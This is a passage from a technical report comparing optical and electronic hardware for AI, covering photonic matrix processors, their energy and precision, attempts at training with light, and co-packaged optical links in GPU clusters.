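Zhu and colleagues compared an interferometer mesh, a microring weight bank and a crossbar that modulates both operands, using a simulator that adds up the energy of lasers, modulators, detectors, converters and memory. Each processor had eight 8 × 8 cores with 12 wavelengths, used 8-bit numbers and ran at 5 gigahertz. The first task was an ordinary layer that turns 512 numbers into 1,024, for a batch of four vectors. The second was an attention product with the same number of MACs, about 2.1 million, but the mesh could not run it.

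The crossbar did best. It was more energy-efficient than the B200, and its combination of efficiency and speed per unit of chip area was competitive with the older A100's. The mesh and the weight bank had large overheads from converting data, moving it and setting the weights.

The researchers then varied one property at a time. Larger cores and more wavelengths generally improved efficiency because they spread the fixed energy use over more multiplications. Raising the clock speed helped less and less, and adding bits reduced efficiency sharply. In these tests, converting and modulating the data, mainly in the DACs and modulators, took more energy than the laser or data movement.

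These results are fairly good evidence that the choice of design matters, but much weaker evidence that optics beats GPUs. The same research group developed the crossbar and the simulator, and the results are simulations of very small-scale hardware. If all its multipliers worked in every cycle, the crossbar would do about 31 trillion MACs per second, so matching one B200's 8-bit peak would take more than 70 crossbars. The small batches, though, put the mesh and the weight bank at a disadvantage.

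Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues reached less favorable conclusions in 2025. They estimated maximum efficiencies of 15 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W) for microring banks, 10 for meshes and 0.4 for crossbars with absorbers, which differ from the crossbar in the simulation. The B200's 8-bit peak corresponds to 4.5 TOPS/W if a MAC counts as two operations. The optical estimates assume ideal passive components and an accuracy comparable to 4-bit weights, and the microring figure also assumes that the weights hold their setting without power. The paper also lists 9.76 TOPS/W for IBM's Hermes, an analog chip that calculates with electricity. Optical processors may therefore have to compete with other new kinds of chip as well as with GPUs.

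### What free arithmetic would be worth

Suppose that matrix arithmetic accounts for a share p of a system's energy. If optics did this arithmetic for nothing, the system would still use the remaining 1 − p, so its efficiency could improve by at most

1 / (1 − p).

If arithmetic uses a fraction p of a system's energy, and doing it optically takes 1/g of the original arithmetic energy, the whole system becomes 1/(1 − p + p/g) times as efficient. However large g is, the improvement cannot exceed a factor of 2 if p is 50%, 5 if it is 80% and 20 if it is 95%. With p at 50%, the 13-fold saving from the worked example would make the whole system 1.9 times as efficient.

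The value of p is hard to estimate. Hamerly and colleagues wrote that even highly optimized digital chips used most of their energy to move data, which would put p below 50%. Their sources describe chips from the 2010s, though, and that share may differ in current GPUs. The estimate should include all the energy that optics would eliminate, not only the energy used by the multiplying circuits, because a beam that reaches many multipliers at once also replaces some of the wiring.

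The power used by the rest of the server roughly limits how much an optical processor could improve efficiency. If an H100 draws 700 watts, or 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server, as assumed earlier, the GPU accounts for 54% of the total. A replacement that used no energy would make the system only 2.2 times as efficient. If optics halved the GPU's energy use, the system would be 1.4 times as efficient.

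### Why published figures disagree

Published efficiencies for optical processors differ by several orders of magnitude, partly because some are for hardware that nobody has built. *Multi-channel Optical Vision Model* (2026) reports 0.0104 TOPS/W for its existing system, which draws 30 watts. It also gives a theoretical efficiency over 4,000 times as high, 45.57 TOPS/W, for a more developed version with similar power use.

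Researchers also differ in which parts of the system they count. Some count only the chip, while others include the laser, the control electronics or the whole apparatus. Hadia and colleagues plot the devices on the same axes but, for this reason, decline to calculate how much better one is than another. One of these devices, a lithium niobate circuit with a built-in laser, has an estimated efficiency of only 0.11 TOPS/W.

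The way operations are counted can distort the result even more. *Manifold partitioning induced sequential optical reasoning and decision framework for photonic computing* (2026) credits a single optical layer with 42.32 trillion operations per pass. At 60 passes per second, that is 2,539 TOPS, more than an H100's 8-bit peak. The count equals two operations for every pairing of 4.6 million inputs with 4.6 million outputs, so it appears to treat every pixel as connected to every other. The paper also reports an efficiency of 23.3 TOPS/W, but dividing 2,539 TOPS by the stated 43 watts gives 59 TOPS/W.

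Optical researchers, including Hamerly, have themselves criticized this way of counting. In *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined 16 recent papers on systems in which optics takes over part of a digital network. None of the papers tested replacing only the optical part with a standard digital component, and none isolated the optics' contribution in its speed or energy claims.

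One test used a system that generates images of handwritten digits. A digital network produces a pattern, light carries it through a layer with 160,000 adjustable pixels, and a camera records the image. In simulation, the optical part did about as well as a small digital network that needs 1.05 million FLOP per image. Counting operations for every pairing of an input pixel with a camera pixel, with 102,400 of each, would give 21 billion, or 20,000 times as many. A different digital network with 75,000 parameters produced much better images than the optical part.

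Ma and colleagues propose comparing the energy an optical system uses per completed task with that of a digital network that performs equally well. This makes sense for systems whose optics have no simple digital equivalent. For a processor that multiplies ordinary matrices, researchers can count the operations in the matrix product, but they still have to state the precision and include the energy used by all the electronics.

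Even a correct efficiency figure may not apply to another task. *Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026) makes this point about chips that calculate inside their memory. Their TOPS/W is often given for numbers of 8 bits or fewer, and a value for the best batch size may not hold for other uses. If the data comes from external memory, bandwidth may limit the system before arithmetic does.

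### Reuse, fewer bits and larger arrays

Supporters of optical computing have reasonable answers to several of these objections. Reusing weights largely solves the problem of loading them, because training sends thousands of tokens through each layer. Hamerly and colleagues also suggest splitting the light that carries the weights among many processors, so that one conversion serves all of them. But in the worked example at N = 64, where each weight is used 8,192 times, loading accounts for only 11 of the 400 femtojoules, so more reuse could save little more and would not reduce the energy spent on inputs and outputs.

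Lower precision could bring a larger energy saving. In Anderson and colleagues' simulations, cutting inputs to 5 bits and outputs to 7 raised a language model's loss only from 3.006 to 3.007, but with 5-bit outputs it rose to 3.40. These tests covered only running a trained model, so they don't show that the same precision is enough for computing gradients.

Gong and colleagues got around the limit by cutting long numbers into short slices, multiplying the slices with light and adding up the results digitally. Each 8-bit number becomes two 4-bit slices, so multiplying two such numbers takes four multiplications instead of one. Slicing reduced the error of whole sums to below 1%, but it uses the optical hardware for longer and requires more readings.

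GPUs also become more efficient when they use shorter numbers. Anderson and colleagues project that a future 4-bit optical system could have an energy advantage of more than 100,000 times for their largest imagined model, but they acknowledge that the comparison is with the A100's 16-bit performance. The projection also cuts converter energy to 1/32. If each bit removed halves the energy, a twofold better converter and a reduction from 8 bits to 4 would give that figure. This would be hard to justify for the inputs, because their main estimate already used 5-bit inputs.

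Larger arrays would help most, since they reduce the energy used for conversions. Adapting the models could also help. Anderson and colleagues estimate that putting all of GPT-3's parameters into a single, very wide layer would raise the optical energy advantage from about 80 to 1,600 times. They leave open how well such a model would work, and such a wide layer would need an even larger array.

Digital chips will improve while these arrays are being developed. Anderson and colleagues cite a tenfold gain in digital efficiency every seven years. At that rate, digital chips would become 27 times as efficient in a decade, and the 140-fold advantage for the 530-billion-parameter model would shrink to about fivefold. The advantage could shrink less than that, because memory and converters that use less energy would also make optical processors more efficient.

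## What optical processors have been shown to run and to train

Most energy estimates for optical processors describe hardware that nobody has built. Existing optical processors have run real neural networks, including small language models, with accuracy close to that of digital chips. But they were almost always doing inference, which means running a network that a digital computer has already trained. The networks that researchers have trained with light are either very small or were trained mostly with electronics.

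### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter's processor has run the widest range of networks. It has six chips in one package and four cores that each multiply by a 128 × 128 matrix. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, which accompanied a paper in *Nature* in April 2025, reports that the processor has run the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a DeepMind algorithm for playing Atari games. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* also lists NanoGPT, a small text generator that the team tested on Shakespeare, and a program that outlines animals in photographs.

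The company says the accuracy came close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic, and that its engineers didn't have to retrain or modify the networks to suit the hardware. This is a real advance, since Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* notes that poor accuracy had been a big problem with earlier optical processors. The article also compares the language models BERT and NanoGPT to those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which have the same basic architecture but are thousands of times larger.

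Lightmatter reports a speed of 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. Four 128 × 128 cores would reach exactly that speed if each processed 500 million vectors per second and no multiplier was ever idle, so this is evidently a peak speed, not one measured on a network. The H100's 16-bit peak is 15 times as high. Per watt, Lightmatter's processor does about 0.8 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 1.4 trillion. The 78 watts also exclude the rest of the server, in which two Intel processors manage up to eight of Lightmatter's.

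A research prototype can't reasonably be expected to beat a mature product, and the team told Physics World that the design could grow to 512 × 512, with 16 times as many multipliers per core. But chip area may be a harder problem than power. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put the processor's speed at 0.047 trillion operations per second per square millimeter, about a thirtieth of the figure for IBM's electronic analog chip. Because the processor applies its weights electronically, its accuracy is also weaker evidence for multiplying with light than it first appears.

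### Optimization machines and company demonstrations

Lightelligence published its accelerator, PACE, in *Nature* at the same time. According to Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light*, PACE has more than 16,000 optical components, holds a 64 × 64 matrix and runs at up to 1 gigahertz. Its developers tested it on Ising problems, which involve setting many two-way switches to satisfy as many preferences as possible about which pairs should match. A typical solver multiplies its current guess by a matrix of these preferences, uses the result to choose the next guess, and repeats this many times. Each round must wait for the previous one, so a short delay matters more than a large number of multiplications per second.

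Hua, Divita and Yu (2025), in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*, report that PACE has a delay of as little as 3 nanoseconds per round. This suits PACE's task, but the speed of training a large network depends mostly on throughput. Multiplying by a 64 × 64 matrix at 1 gigahertz amounts to 4.1 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, less than 1% of the H100's 16-bit peak.

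Microsoft's analog optical computer is also designed both to solve optimization problems and to run trained networks, as Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues describe in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (*Nature*, 2025).

The German company Q.ANT has announced more ambitious workloads, but with much less evidence. At a conference in Hamburg in June 2026, it showed its second-generation processor running two networks. One was a diffusion model, which generates an image by running the same network repeatedly, and the other was TiRex, a recurrent network that predicts how a series of measurements will continue. According to ServerNews, Q.ANT later that year ran a large language model on a newer version of the processor together with an AMD GPU.

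These are unchecked company claims. Neither ServerNews nor StorageNewsletter's *ISC 2026* (2026), which carries the June announcement, gives the size of any model, its accuracy or the power used. Q.ANT's figure of 30 times the energy efficiency of ordinary processors is a target, and it covers only the optical circuit. Björn Ommer, who led the research behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, says in the announcement that it would be exciting if optical hardware could run such models efficiently and reliably, but he does not claim that it can. ServerNews describes the later demonstration as the first large language model to run with optical computing, but it is hard to say what this adds to Lightmatter's NanoGPT without knowing how much of the work the GPU did. Q.ANT presents its processors as additions to CPUs and GPUs, not replacements.

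### A small core with detailed measurements

Academic groups have built smaller processors but tend to publish more about them. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes an optical crossbar fitted into a standard server rack and connected to PyTorch, so programmers can use it much as they would a GPU. The crossbar has nine inputs and three outputs, so multiplying by an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix would take about 2.5 million passes through it for every token.

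*A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most informative measurements, from a chip that holds a 16 × 16 matrix. The chip represents each number as the difference in brightness between two wavelengths, so inputs and weights can both be negative. Voltages set the weights without using heat, which avoids the power use and heat leakage of the silicon meshes.

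The researchers measured 1.28 million products and report a precision of 8.2 effective bits. They calculate this from the ratio of the full output range, −1 to 1, to the typical error, about 0.0067. They note that this isn't the usual definition of effective bits. Rounding to 8 bits over the same range gives a typical error of only 0.0023. The core's typical error is about the same as that of 6.4-bit rounding.

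For 256 × 256 matrices, which the core processed in 256 pieces, the reported precision rises to 9.87 bits, but that figure is relative to the largest sum a row of weights could produce. Actual sums are much smaller because positive and negative products mostly cancel. If the inputs and weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the error is about 5% of a typical sum.

That was still good enough to run BERT-mini, a small language model, on the task of sorting news articles into four categories. BERT-mini has four layers and is 256 numbers wide, so its matrix products use about 3 million weights if its layers have the usual proportions. The core did the main matrix products, including those in attention, and electronics did everything else. The model classified 90.5% of 200 test articles correctly, compared with 93.0% for the fully digital version. The difference is five articles, so the true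 loss of accuracy could be close to zero or twice as large.

The precision tests ran far below the core's claimed peak speed. Ren and colleagues give a peak of 51.2 trillion operations per second, which assumes 50 billion input vectors per second and counts the two wavelengths as separate calculations. The usual count of two operations per multiply-accumulate gives 25.6 trillion. The electronics that drove the core in the tests handled only a million samples per second. At one vector per sample, BERT-mini would take about 1.6 seconds per article of 128 tokens. Reaching 50 billion vectors per second with the same laser would leave 1/50,000 as much light for each reading, and shot noise would be about 220 times as large relative to the signal. Nobody knows yet how much precision would remain, because some of the present error comes from calibration rather than noise. The researchers also calculated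 the core's energy efficiency from the electrical load of its modulators, leaving out the laser, the converters and the memory.

### Why training is harder

A trained classifier gives the right answer as long as the correct category gets the highest score, so moderate errors in each layer often don't change its answer. Training is more sensitive to errors, because errors in the gradients end up in the weights. Gradients also vary widely in size, while an analog device makes roughly the same absolute error for small numbers as for large ones. With an error of 0.0067, a gradient of 0.5 is accurate to about 1%, but a gradient of 0.002 is smaller than the error. Floating-point numbers don't have this problem, because their exponents give small numbers the same relative precision as large ones.

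Multiplying all the gradients by a constant before they enter the optics reduces the damage if all of them are small, but not if some are a thousand times as large as others. Averaging over a batch of 200 examples also helps, because it shrinks random errors by a factor of 14, from 0.0067 to about 0.0005. Gradient descent already copes with random error from sampling the data, so a moderately noisy processor might train a network well. Errors that repeat, such as those from a badly calibrated weight, are more dangerous because averaging doesn't remove them.

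Training also changes every weight at every step, while a processor used for inference can keep the same weights for months if it has room for them. The chip described in *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* avoids slow rewriting by sending both the inputs and the weights as light. It can change a weight 60 billion times a second, and its developers trained it to classify images of 112 × 112 pixels. But it consists of one laser, two modulators and a receiver, so it does only one multiplication at a time. Matching the H100's 16-bit peak would take about 8,000 of these chips.

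An optical processor that uses ordinary backpropagation has to convert the signal to digital form at every layer, because the backward pass needs the saved activations. During inference, a processor could in principle keep the signal as light from the first layer to the last and avoid most of those conversions.

### Training on a digital computer and copying the weights

Engineers can avoid all of these problems by training the network on GPUs and copying the finished weights to the optical chip. Shen and colleagues ran their vowel network this way, as did Ren and colleagues with BERT-mini. However, this method still uses GPUs for training, and the copied network can lose accuracy because real chips differ from the ideal model of the chip.

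Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim (2025), in *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training*, measured how bad this loss can be. Their silicon chip, designed at Nokia Bell Labs and made at a commercial foundry, holds a network with two inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output. The network had to classify 200 points in a square divided like a 2 × 2 checkerboard, with opposite corners in the same class. No single straight line can separate the two classes, so the network needs its hidden layer.

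The experiment compared three versions of a network, each with five different sets of starting weights. The version trained and tested on a digital computer did well every time. When digitally trained weights were copied to the chip, accuracy varied considerably from one trial to the next. Training on the chip itself matched the digital network's results, with a best accuracy of 92.5%, because the weights adjusted to the chip's flaws during training.

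This is good evidence that training on the chip works better than copying digitally trained weights to it without calibration. It is weaker evidence for training on a carefully calibrated chip, because the digital training used no information about the real devices. Lightmatter and Ren's group both got good results from copied weights on hardware with better control. A compromise called physics-aware training, which *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) lists among the options, uses the real chip for the forward pass and a digital model of it for the backward pass. The network then learns to tolerate the chip's flaws, but a digital computer still calculates the gradients.

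### Sending the error backward through the chip

Optics has an advantage in the backward pass, where backpropagation multiplies by the transposed weight matrix. A mesh of interferometers can do this without reprogramming if light enters from the output side, because the light then passes through the same devices in reverse.

Hughes, Minkov and colleagues (2018), in *Training of photonic neural networks through in situ backpropagation*, showed how to get the gradients as well. The procedure takes three passes of light. In the first, the example travels forward, and detectors record the light's power at every adjustable phase shifter. Next, the error travels backward from the output, and the detectors record the power again. Then the original input travels forward once more, together with a reversed copy of the error light that came out at the input side. If the two fields at some phase shifter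 are x and e, with their phases lined up, the three readings give

(x + e)² − x² − e² = 2xe.

With x = 3 and e = 0.5, this is 12.25 − 9 − 0.25 = 3. The product of the forward signal and the error signal gives the gradient for that phase shifter. The method adjusts the phase shifters directly, so it also avoids the slow calculation that converts a weight matrix into mesh settings.

Hughes and colleagues tested this only in simulation. Pai, Sun and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it on a chip, in *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks* (*Science*, 2023). They trained a three-layer network with four optical channels to solve simple classification tasks. The preprint, *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks* (2022), also evaluates a way to keep both the gradient measurement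 and the chip's voltage updates analog.

Scaling this up would be difficult. Every phase shifter needs its power measured at every stage of training, either by a built-in detector or by an infrared camera that picks up scattered light. Pai told Laser Focus World (*Photonic neural network chip makes calculations a breeze*) that a digital computer still calculated the nonlinear functions. The heaters that set the weights were also slow, used a lot of power, and disturbed one another. Ashtiani and colleagues add that the chip held only one layer, so a deeper network had to use it repeatedly, with a digital computer working between passes.

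One optical chip has separate circuits for the forward and backward passes, including the nonlinear functions. If a neuron's function turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The same kind of light attenuator can produce both the function and its slope, but the slope requires a much higher amplifier gain. A microcontroller still stores the training data and intermediate results, applies the output neuron's nonlinear function and calculates the loss.

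Ren and colleagues also trained a 65-parameter network, with two inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output, on their lithium niobate core. The task was a noisy version of the same checkerboard problem. After 80 passes through 200 training points, the network classified 94% of them correctly. The researchers report a single run and measured this accuracy on the training points, so the result shows that the training loop works but not how well the network would do on new data.

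The experiment also lost part of the advantage of optics when computing the weight gradients, which account for about a third of the arithmetic in training. The core measured each product of an error and an activation separately, and the electronic controller added them up over the batch. Optical multiplication is attractive mostly because it can add many products in a single reading. A larger system could do these sums optically too, but somebody would have to show that the gradients stay accurate enough.

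### Learning from forward passes alone

An alternative to the backward pass is to change the weights slightly and measure whether the loss goes up or down. This needs no stored activations and no model of the chip, so the signal can stay optical throughout.

A chip from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) works this way, and it also calculates its nonlinear functions without leaving the optical domain. The researchers, who included Ryan Hamerly and Lightmatter founder Nicholas Harris, published their results in *Nature Photonics* in 2024, according to MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency*. SciTechDaily reports accuracy above 96% during training and above 92% during inference. Saumil Bandyopadhyay, the lead author, suggested using such chips to process signals that are already optical, in navigation or telecommunications,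 and in systems that have to learn in real time. These uses suit a small, fast network, and none of them involves training a large one.

Forward-only methods are limited because they must estimate the gradient for every weight from a single number, the change in loss. Changing one weight at a time would take at least one pass per weight, so a common shortcut changes all the weights together, each up or down at random. The estimate for each weight is the rate at which the loss rises, with the sign flipped if that weight went down. Suppose a network has two weights whose true gradients are 3 and 1. If both go up, the loss rises at a rate of 3 + 1 = 4, and both estimates are 4. If the first goes up and the second goes down, the rate is 3 − 1 = 2, and the estimates are 2 and −2. The estimates average to the correct values, 3 and 1, but individual estimates are off by 1 for the first weight and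 3 for the second.

With N weights of similar importance, the error in one gradient estimate is about √N times the size of the true gradient, or about 8 times for 65 weights and 32,000 times for a billion. Averaging until the error is no larger than the gradient takes about N trials, so a billion-parameter network would need about a billion trials per step, while backpropagation takes about as much computation as three forward passes. The billion-trial figure is close to a worst case, because training can make progress with very noisy gradients and some networks depend on far fewer directions than they have weights. Still, training a small chip this way gives little reason to expect that the method would work on a large model.

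Other search methods have similar limits. The 2025 review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* lists a chip trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations. The chip reached 93.3% accuracy on Iris, a dataset with four measurements for each of 150 flowers.

### Direct feedback alignment

Direct feedback alignment keeps a backward pass but makes it simpler. In ordinary backpropagation, the error reaches an early layer only after it has gone through the transposed weights of all the later ones. In direct feedback alignment, each layer l gets the output error e directly, multiplied by a random matrix B that never changes:

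error for layer l = (B × e) × slope of the layer's nonlinear function.

All layers can therefore calculate their updates at the same time. Random feedback can train a network because the forward weights adjust during training until the random signals point in roughly the same direction as the true gradients.

In *Silicon Photonic Architecture for Training Deep Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment*, Filipovich, Guo and colleagues (2021) proposed using microrings to compute the matrix products for this method. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, using results from multiply-accumulate operations on a chip. The 2025 review gives an accuracy of 96.33%, whereas simple digital networks commonly reach about 98%. The proposed design is projected to perform trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, using less than a picojoule for each.

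The French company LightOn has applied the method to transformers. Because the random matrices never change, a material that scatters light can replace them. Passing light through the material amounts to multiplying by an enormous random matrix that nobody has to program. The website Live in the Future lists an optical processor of this type that helped train networks with a billion parameters, at 1,500 trillion operations per second and 30 watts. The site isn't very reliable, so these figures are best treated as rough claims.

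Even if they are right, the light did only a small part of the training. A scattering material can't hold weights that change, so electronics has to do the forward pass and calculate the weight gradients. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, those two jobs take 4 of the 6. If the optics did the remaining third instantly, training would be at most 1.5 times as fast. The operation count also overstates what the optics contributed, because it counts multiplications by random numbers that are no use for anything else in training. The updates only approximate the true gradient, so a language model trained this way might not be as good as one trained with backpropagation.

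### The distance to a frontier training run

The table uses the 6 × N × D rule to estimate the training compute of these experiments and compares it with the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP used in the largest training run known in 2024. Developers have probably done larger runs since then, which would widen the gap.

| Network | Parameters | Work done with light | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 5 × 10²⁵ |
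|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashtiani and colleagues | 24 weights | Most of both passes | 3 × 10⁵ | 20 |
| Ren and colleagues | 65 | All matrix products | 6 × 10⁶ | 19 |
| Handwritten digits, assumed size | 1 million | Varies | 7 × 10¹² | 13 |
| Random feedback from a scattering material | About 1 billion | Error signals only | 10²⁰, if trained on 20 tokens per parameter | 5 to 6 |

The third row is a generous guess that assumes 20 passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images. The last row is also uncertain, because it assumes the usual ratio of data to parameters, and an experimental run may well have used less data. An H100 running at 400 teraFLOP/s could do the arithmetic in the second row in 16 nanoseconds.

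These gaps partly reflect the researchers' aims. Ashtiani and colleagues wanted to make small optical networks more reliable, and they write that a large general-purpose optical processor able to compete with GPUs "seems to be a distant goal". A tiny network is enough to test a training method, and nobody would expect a first experiment to be close to the size of a frontier model.

Ren and colleagues' core ran BERT-mini, a language model with about 3 million weights, but the largest network it trained had only 65 parameters, roughly 1/50,000 as many. Training BERT-mini on the core and testing it on new articles would show whether the core computes gradients accurately enough for a real task. The experiment looks feasible but slow. At a million vectors per second, one pass through the dataset's 120,000 training articles would take about six and a half days, assuming the whole core is in use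 and no time is lost loading weights.

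## Where light already works in AI clusters: the links between chips

No optical processor has trained a large network, but every large AI cluster already uses light to carry data. Carrying data with light is much easier than calculating with it, because the signal is digital. A common scheme uses four levels of brightness, each standing for two bits. The receiver recovers the bits exactly as long as it can tell the four levels apart, so a small error in brightness that would spoil an analog multiplication does no harm.

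### Why copper falls short at high data rates

An electrical signal loses power to the resistance of the wire and to the insulation around it. High-frequency current flows only near the surface of a wire, so its resistance grows with the square root of the frequency. The loss in the insulation grows in proportion to the frequency. Doubling the data rate therefore multiplies the total loss, in decibels, by between 1.4 and 2.

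The loss in decibels is also proportional to length, so if 1% of a signal's power survives 2 meters of cable, only 0.01% survives 4 meters. According to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), copper reaches 2 meters at best when each lane (one channel of a cable) carries 200 gigabits per second. At 400 gigabits per second, with nothing else changed, copper's reach would be between 1 and 1.4 meters.

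Optical fiber hardly has this problem. The light in these links has a frequency of roughly 200 terahertz, and a 100-gigahertz signal shifts it by less than 0.1%, so the fiber's loss stays practically the same at any data rate. Over a kilometer, the light loses less than a tenth of its power.

Ordinary data centers can use copper inside the rack because each rack has its own switch. In large GPU clusters, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, the switches are at the end of a row of racks, too far away for copper. Each GPU then needs an optical link to its switch, and the switches need optical links to each other. A site with 400,000 GPUs needs more than 2.4 million optical transceivers, according to *Lumilens leaves stealth at $5.5bn to fix AI's wiring problem* (Dina, 2026).

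### From electrical signal to light and back

A pluggable transceiver is a module that plugs into the front panel of a switch or server. Data passes through a link between two of them in five steps:

1. The sending chip turns the data into a fast electrical signal, which crosses 15 to 30 centimeters of circuit board to reach the transceiver.
2. A signal processor in the transceiver cleans up the signal, which by then may have lost 22 decibels, or more than 99% of its power.
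3. A modulator uses the signal to vary the brightness of a laser beam.
4. The beam travels through the fiber to the other transceiver.
5. A photodetector turns the light into a current. Another signal processor recovers the data and sends it on to the receiving chip.

A transceiver's energy per bit is its power divided by its data rate. The table combines measurements that Meta presented at a 2025 conference, as reported by Patel and colleagues, with NVIDIA's figures for its own products. NVIDIA gives power per port, so its energy per bit in the table depends on the assumption that these are the 1.6-terabit ports it describes elsewhere. In co-packaged optics, the optical parts sit next to the switch chip.

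| Optics | Power | Data rate | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable (Meta) | 15 W | 0.8 Tb/s | 18.8 pJ |
| Co-packaged, Broadcom switch (Meta) | 5.4 W | 0.8 Tb/s | 6.8 pJ |
| Pluggable (NVIDIA) | 25 W | 1.6 Tb/s | 15.6 pJ |
| Co-packaged, NVIDIA switch (NVIDIA) | 5 W | 1.6 Tb/s | 3.1 pJ |

NVIDIA's last figure may be incomplete. Patel and colleagues estimate that another of NVIDIA's co-packaged switches uses 4 to 5 watts for every 0.8 terabits per second, or 5 to 6 picojoules per bit, including the lasers.

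A passive copper cable has no powered parts, so it adds nothing to these totals. The chips at each end use energy to send and receive the electrical signal, but they also do this with a pluggable transceiver. Where a passive cable is long enough, it saves roughly all of the transceiver's 16 to 19 picojoules per bit. It saves less compared with co-packaged optics, because the electrical signal travels only a few millimeters to the optics and the chip can use a weaker transmitter.

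Sending one 16-bit number through pluggable optics takes 300 picojoules by Meta's measurements, about as much energy as 210 multiply-accumulates on an H100 at its peak. Co-packaged optics reduces this to about 77.

### Co-packaged switches and how many have shipped

The weak point of a pluggable link is the circuit board that the electrical signal crosses before it is converted to light. In a co-packaged switch, the modulators and detectors sit in the same package as the switch chip, and the fiber plugs straight into the switch. This shorter electrical path cuts the loss from 22 decibels to 4, so 63 times as much of the signal's power arrives, and the link doesn't need the extra signal processors. The lasers stay outside the package, where they run cooler and technicians can replace them.

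Broadcom and NVIDIA both sell such switches. Broadcom's Bailly handles 51.2 terabits per second, and Broadcom (2025) announced in October that it was shipping Davisson, which handles 102.4. NVIDIA's Quantum-X Photonics, for InfiniBand networks, has 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second. Its Spectrum-X Photonics, for Ethernet, has up to 512.

Shipments are still small. In July 2026 the market research firm TrendForce found that NVIDIA had begun shipping Spectrum-X switches to selected partners and that Broadcom's shipments of Bailly remained limited, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. A month later StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* reported that Spectrum-X was in full production, but that term describes the state of the factories rather than the number of switches. TrendForce expects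 large volumes in 2027 and 2028, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN.

In November 2026 the cloud company Lambda announced what it called the first large-scale deployment, which connects more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec through Quantum-X switches. Lambda compared them with pluggable optics and found identical throughput, as expected from ports of the same speed. Latency was 3.8% lower within a rack and 10.1% lower across a pod, a much larger group of machines. The optics also ran cooler, with a median temperature of 36°C instead of 51°C. Lambda has an interest in promoting the technology, but its claims are modest.

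### Failures and repairs

Reliability matters more than latency here, since a broken link can stop a whole training job. In different announcements, NVIDIA claims that co-packaged optics is 10 or 15 times as reliable as pluggable optics. Meta's tests of Broadcom's switches are better evidence because Meta is a potential customer and reported how long the devices ran.

Converge Digest reported an early result of one million port-hours without a link flap (a momentary loss of connection). If flaps happen at random, this result is still compatible with a true rate of up to three per million port-hours, so a cluster with a million ports could have three every hour.

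Meta later accumulated about 15 million device-hours on co-packaged optics and two million on pluggable modules. Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, told a conference that the co-packaged devices ran about five times as long between failures, according to Converge Digest. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* gives an average of 2.5 million hours between failures for the co-packaged devices, which implies about 500,000 for pluggable modules. At that rate, a site with 2.4 million pluggable transceivers would have almost five failures an hour, compared with about one if co-packaged devices could replace all of them one for one.

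A failure can do more damage in a co-packaged switch, though. A technician can replace a pluggable module in seconds, and traffic can usually take another route in the meantime. A faulty optical engine may disable several ports, and repairing it can require removing the whole switch. Removable lasers solve part of this problem, but Quantum-X has 18 light sources for its 144 ports, so a failed source could affect eight ports. Alduino said that Meta had not yet seen a co-packaged failure it couldn't repair, but that "what really matters is whether the link stays up". Firmware faults and brief resets can also interrupt a link even when no component has failed.

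### What a cluster would gain

Optical transceivers use a small share of a cluster's power. Patel and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs draws 435 megawatts, and that the transceivers use 17 of those. In their model, co-packaged switches cut the power of a three-layer network by 23%. That network uses only 9% of the cluster's power, so the switches cut the cluster's total by 2%.

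The saving doubles to 4% if the new switches have enough ports to remove a layer. With k ports per switch and L layers, a network can connect at most

2 × (k/2)^L

accelerators. Two layers of 128-port switches can connect 8,192, and two layers of 512-port switches can connect 131,072. But an operator doesn't need co-packaged optics for this. Broadcom (2026) advertises the same two-layer size for its ordinary Tomahawk 6 chip, which reaches 512 ports by giving each one 200 gigabits per second instead of 800.

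The cheaper optical parts in a Quantum-X switch also save the buyer less than their cost suggests. They cost an estimated $35,000 to $40,000, while the transceivers they replace cost about $72,000. But with a 60% gross margin for the switch maker, the buyer would pay $80,000 to $90,000 for the optical parts. Patel and colleagues still expect buyers to save a total of 3 to 7% of the cluster's cost, mainly because they assume that buyers would otherwise pay NVIDIA's higher prices for transceivers.

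A faster link, as opposed to a more efficient one, could shorten training. Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds and the GPUs spend 3 of them waiting for data. A link twice as fast cuts the wait to 1.5 seconds and the step to 8.5, so training runs 1.18 times as fast. In general, if c is the share of time spent waiting and s is the factor by which the link speeds up, training runs 1 / (1 − c + c/s) times as fast. This is the same formula as the one for the energy saved by optical arithmetic. The table includes a ninefold speed-up because NVLink is nine times as fast as the network between servers in NVIDIA's GB300 systems.

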